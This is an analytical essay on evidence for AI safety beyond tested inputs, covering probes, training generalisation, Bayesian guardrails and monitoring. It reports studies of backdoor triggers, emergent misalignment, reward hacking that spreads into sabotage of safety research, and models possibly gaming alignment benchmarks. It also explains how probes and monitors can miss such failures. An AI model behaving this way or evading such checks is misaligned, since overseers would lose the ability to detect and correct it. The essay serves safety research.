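Testers see only a sample of a model's behaviour, but its developer can inspect all its weights. The same weights produce the answers to tested and untested inputs, so facts that follow from the weights alone can be established without overlap. Certified Lipschitz constants are one example, although those known for large language models are far too loose to help.

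Most internal evidence comes from a model's activations, which researchers can record only for inputs they have. Researchers often use these activations to train a probe, a simple classifier meant to detect something about the model's internal state, such as whether it is about to deceive the user.

Suppose the developer in the running example blocks every answer that a probe flags. If the probe misses 10% of failures on untested inputs, the worst case is the same as with a filter that lets through one untested input in ten. But a miss rate of 10% on tested inputs does not show that the miss rate is 10% elsewhere. If the probe relied on a feature that happened to accompany failures in the tests, it could miss every failure on untested inputs, and the original worst-case bounds would still apply. Using the probe therefore replaces an assumption about the model with one about the probe, and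 the developer must separately justify applying the probe's tested miss rate to untested inputs.

Activations might make that argument easier. Two requests with no words in common can produce similar activations, so overlap could hold for activations even when it fails for texts. If two inputs had exactly the same activations at some layer, the later layers would give the same probabilities for the next token. This follows from how the network computes its output and needs no assumption about behaviour.

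But exact matches are rare, so the developer would again need a limit on how fast outputs change with activations. The same output can be right for one input and wrong for another, so the argument works best for failures that anyone can recognise from the output alone, such as revealing a password.

Finding a mechanism raises a similar difficulty. If disabling a group of components stops a model from refusing dangerous requests, researchers have shown what causes refusals on the requests they studied. On an untested request, that group might not activate, or some other component might override it. A hidden trigger is the clearest example, because the components that carry out the bad behaviour may do nothing on any tested input, and a researcher who studies only active components would then miss them.

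Some evidence suggests that internal structure found in one model carries over to models trained on different data. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied models that had become broadly harmful after further training on narrow sets of bad examples. They took one such model and extracted a direction in its activations that was associated with harmful answers. Removing that direction also reduced harmful answers in models trained on different bad examples. This is better evidence than a good score on familiar data, although the models were closely related.

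Even an accurate probe may not show what a model will do. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which Basu and colleagues found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well they could detect hazards in a model's internal representations and how well the model's output reflected them. The model's activations contained information about hazards that its answers often left out. A developer therefore needs separate evidence that the model will represent a hazard on untested inputs and that it will respond to that hazard.

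### What training makes likely

An unsafe model that matches a safe one on every test is mathematically possible, but a developer can reply that training would never produce it. Training makes many small adjustments to a network's weights and reaches some solutions much more easily than others. The bridge assumption is that if the solutions it reaches easily behave well on tested inputs, they will also behave well on untested ones.

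Good results on ordinary test data do not establish how a network will behave on other kinds of data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues repeatedly trained networks on the same data with the same procedure, changing little more than the random seed. The networks did almost equally well on ordinary test data but differed much more on stress tests, such as pixelated photographs or eye scans from an unfamiliar type of camera. The researchers called this problem underspecification because good performance on the test data does not determine which of many networks the developer will get.

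A developer can look for underspecification without knowing any correct answers. Suppose two training runs produce models that disagree on 4% of a sample of untested questions, each with one right answer. At least one model is wrong on each question where they disagree, so their average failure rate on the sample is at least 2%. Agreement is less informative, because every model may have learned the same mistake.

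Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) made the problem precise for language models in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*. A language model learns by reducing its loss, which for texts x is on average

−Σ p(x) log q(x),

where p(x) is the probability of a text in the data and q(x) is the probability that the model gives it. A text that never occurs in the data has p(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model would do with it.

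The position paper gives the example of an artificial language in which every text is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. No text starts with b, so two models can match the language perfectly and still respond differently to a prompt that does. One might add enough a's to equal the number of b's, while the other continues without matching the counts. More data from the same language would never separate them. Any preference between them has to come from the training process, so the paper calls for more study of which models that process tends to produce.

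Experiments since then show that the preferences can be strong and surprising. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model gave dangerous advice and said that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions chosen to illustrate the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

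When the code was just as insecure but users asked for it for a computer security class, the effect almost disappeared. The spread of bad behaviour therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. It then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise, so ordinary tests, which wouldn't include the phrase, would have missed the problem.

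This evidence partly supports the developer's reply. The model's behaviour on code was connected to its behaviour in conversation, so a model's behaviour cannot vary independently on every input. Without the trigger, a few general questions were enough to reveal that something had gone wrong. But a connection helps a developer only if they know which inputs it links and in which direction.

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising each of several possible results would be, with the real results included among them. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Specialists who knew the training procedure generally could not predict its effect on unrelated inputs.

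Later work has made some progress towards prediction. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks used in Anthropic's training. The cheating spread to other misbehaviour, including sabotage of safety research. If implied intentions matter, telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable should stop the spread, even if the model still cheats. The researchers tried this and it worked well. The prediction about this intervention was therefore correct, but the idea doesn't provide a failure rate for an arbitrary kind of input.

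In the same study, standard safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the model continued to misbehave on tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who trained and tested only on conversations would have seen good results and still had a misaligned agent. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that helped, which amounts to expanding the covered region.

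In its risk report, Anthropic uses the training process as evidence, citing experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment. It concludes only that the specific processes behind its July models were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced pervasive, unknown misalignment. Experience with earlier models is relevant if the new training is similar, but a change in scale or method puts the new model outside that experience. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

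### A set of hypotheses that contains the truth

A developer can keep every plausible theory about the behaviour of a model or its surroundings, and act on the most pessimistic one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove that this can give an upper limit on the probability of harm. They have in mind a guardrail that checks each action an AI system proposes and rejects it if the limit is too high.

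Number the theories, and let P(i) be the prior probability of theory i. Call the true theory i*, and let D be the data so far. By Bayes' rule,

1 / P(i* | D) = P(D) / [ P(i*) × P(D | i*) ],

where P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the theories. To find the average of the left-hand side when the true theory generates the data, multiply by P(D | i*) and add up over all possible data. The factor P(D | i*) cancels, leaving

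Σ P(D) / P(i*) ≤ 1 / P(i*).

So on average, 1/P(i* | D) is no higher than it was before any data arrived. The same calculation applies at each later step, so the average never rises. A positive quantity with this property has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ × P(i*).

The guardrail now ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined probability is at most 1, so any theory with a probability of α or more stays. If α is below δ × P(i*), the truth stays too, and

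P(harm | x, truth) ≤ highest P(harm | x, i) among the theories kept.

This holds at every step and for every situation x, with probability at least 1 − δ. The data don't have to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. For example, if the true theory has a prior probability of 1% and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.0005.

The bound handles missing overlap sensibly. Suppose two theories differ only on the failure rate for untested kinds of input, which is 0.1% under one and 20% under the other. Tests on familiar kinds cannot separate them, so both remain under consideration and the upper limit on the failure rate for untested kinds stays at 20%. A guardrail that tolerates a 1% chance of harm would refuse those inputs and accept the tested ones. This is a form of abstention in which disagreement between theories determines which inputs to refuse.

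Caution can make an agent less useful. Bengio and colleagues tried the guardrail on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten options and had to avoid rewards above a danger threshold. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, one of which was always true, so a guarantee with 95% probability required α below about 0.00005. The guardrail rejected almost everything when α was close to zero. With α close to one, it rejected little and the agent often came to harm. Values in between worked better, but those above about 0.001 gave no useful guarantee.

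In this simulation, the researchers knew that the list included the true theory. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a short critique that LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-written posts, raises an objection that still deserves an answer. For a system with open-ended uses, checking that some theory on the list is correct wherever harm could occur looks much like checking that the system understands the world well enough to be safe, so the guarantee would assume what it is meant to prove.

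The charge of circularity seems too strong. Knowing that the true theory is somewhere on a long list is much less than knowing which theory is true, and a developer can make the assumption more credible by lengthening the list. In principle, the list could include every computer program that makes predictions. But the prior probabilities have to add up to one, so a longer list usually leaves less for the true theory. The developer must then choose a smaller α, keep more pessimistic theories and refuse more actions. They also have to choose α without knowing P(i*), because they don't know which theory is true. The objection does succeed against a list short enough to permit useful work, because the developer then needs an argument that nothing important is missing.

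If the true theory is not among those considered, the guarantee no longer applies. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data the probabilities still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. This helps little where overlap fails, because the data determine which theories count as closest. A theory could describe the tested inputs better than any other available theory and still be wrong about every untested one.

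In practice, nobody can calculate exact probabilities for a large collection of realistic theories, so the researchers suggest training a neural network to estimate them. They list the network's errors as an open problem, including the danger that an agent learns to find loopholes in the risk estimate. The network would itself have to work on unfamiliar inputs, so its accuracy there would need separate evidence.

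### Approving a use without understanding the model

Konrad and colleagues think that people who look for internal explanations can expect too much of the wrong evidence. They accept that looking inside a model can reveal faults that behavioural tests miss. The "open-box fallacy" is the further claim that a model's internals should decide whether anyone may deploy it. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

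Under their alternative, which they call calibrated verification, a system gets permission for a specific use. The use must have a defined scope, outputs that outsiders can check, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and conditions for withdrawing the system. Each requirement gets a 1 if it is present and well documented and a 0 if not, and the lowest score decides. A system with excellent test results but no plan for withdrawal would therefore not get permission for a high-stakes use.

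Tying permission to a specific use makes sense when performance is uneven. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly. That problem may have looked similar to the tasks where AI helped, but extrapolating from those tasks would have predicted a benefit instead of harm.

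For inputs outside the approved scope, this approach makes no prediction. It restricts the claim, as trimming does, and one of its proposed measures is the share of actual queries that fall within the scope. For unexpected failures inside the scope, it relies on monitoring and withdrawal. Suppose monitors catch each failure with probability d, independently of the others, and the operator withdraws the system as soon as they catch one. The average number of failures before withdrawal, including the one they catch, is at most

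1/d.

With a detection rate of 50%, that is two failures, whether the system fails once in a hundred uses or once in a million, so the developer doesn't need to estimate u. If withdrawal takes time, more failures can occur during the delay, and their number does depend on the failure rate.

Like staged release, this approach does not help if the first failure is a catastrophe. The detection rate can also vary by kind of failure, and monitors may miss the kinds nobody anticipated. If d falls to 1%, the average rises to 100 failures. The developer therefore needs evidence about how well monitoring works on unfamiliar failures, which again requires extrapolating beyond the data.

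Existing practice falls well short of the proposal. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, of which only 62 had documents describing a forward-looking study of performance after release. The comparison with surgeons is also limited, because hospitals have long experience of how people with a surgeon's training behave in new situations, while a new AI model's training may have changed a few weeks earlier.

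Konrad and colleagues disagree with researchers who study internals less than the title suggests. They agree that internal evidence may be the most direct sign of a deceptive objective, and that it is necessary where nothing else is reliable. They also accept that there is no adequate way to verify some uses. In those cases, their rule does not allow the AI to make consequential decisions by itself, but the AI could still advise a person who remains responsible.

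### What would settle each case

A capability argument would be convincing if skilled evaluators tried hard to get a dangerous result and failed by a wide margin. The evaluators should be able to give the model better tools and train it further on the task, since that makes poor prompting and deliberate underperformance less likely explanations for the failure. Developers could also check whether users of earlier models achieved things that evaluators had judged impossible. The margin has to exceed any improvement expected before the next evaluation. Cotra writes that it is hard to bound risk confidently even over months, so an evaluation of one generation of models should not be used to approve the next.

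To test probes, one team could train hidden failures into copies of a model while a second team uses probes to try to detect them. The second team should have no examples of the kinds of input that trigger the failures. If it caught 29 randomly chosen failures out of 29, it could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than one in ten failures of that sort. Failures that arise in ordinary training might be harder to find than planted ones, so the exercise should also include any natural failures developers have found in older models.

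Claims about the training process need to be tested with predictions made in advance. Before training a model on a new dataset, researchers could state how its behaviour will change on several unrelated kinds of input, including kinds where they expect no change. A theory of generalisation would be more credible if its predictions were more accurate than the simple forecast that nothing outside the training topic will change. The survey conducted before *Emergent Misalignment* was published was a small step towards this, although it measured surprise and didn't test a theory.

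A list of theories is easier to refute than to confirm. The developer can set aside whole kinds of input, calculate the upper limit on harm for each, and then run the tests. If the failure rate is clearly above the limit, either the list does not include the true theory, the developer set α too high, or the data were unusually misleading. Passing many such tests would make the list more credible for inputs that are missing for similar reasons.

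An operator who relies on monitoring can insert artificial failures into live records without telling the monitors, then measure how many they catch and how long a withdrawal would take. People other than the monitoring system's designers should create some of these failures, because the designers are likely to think of failures that the system already detects.
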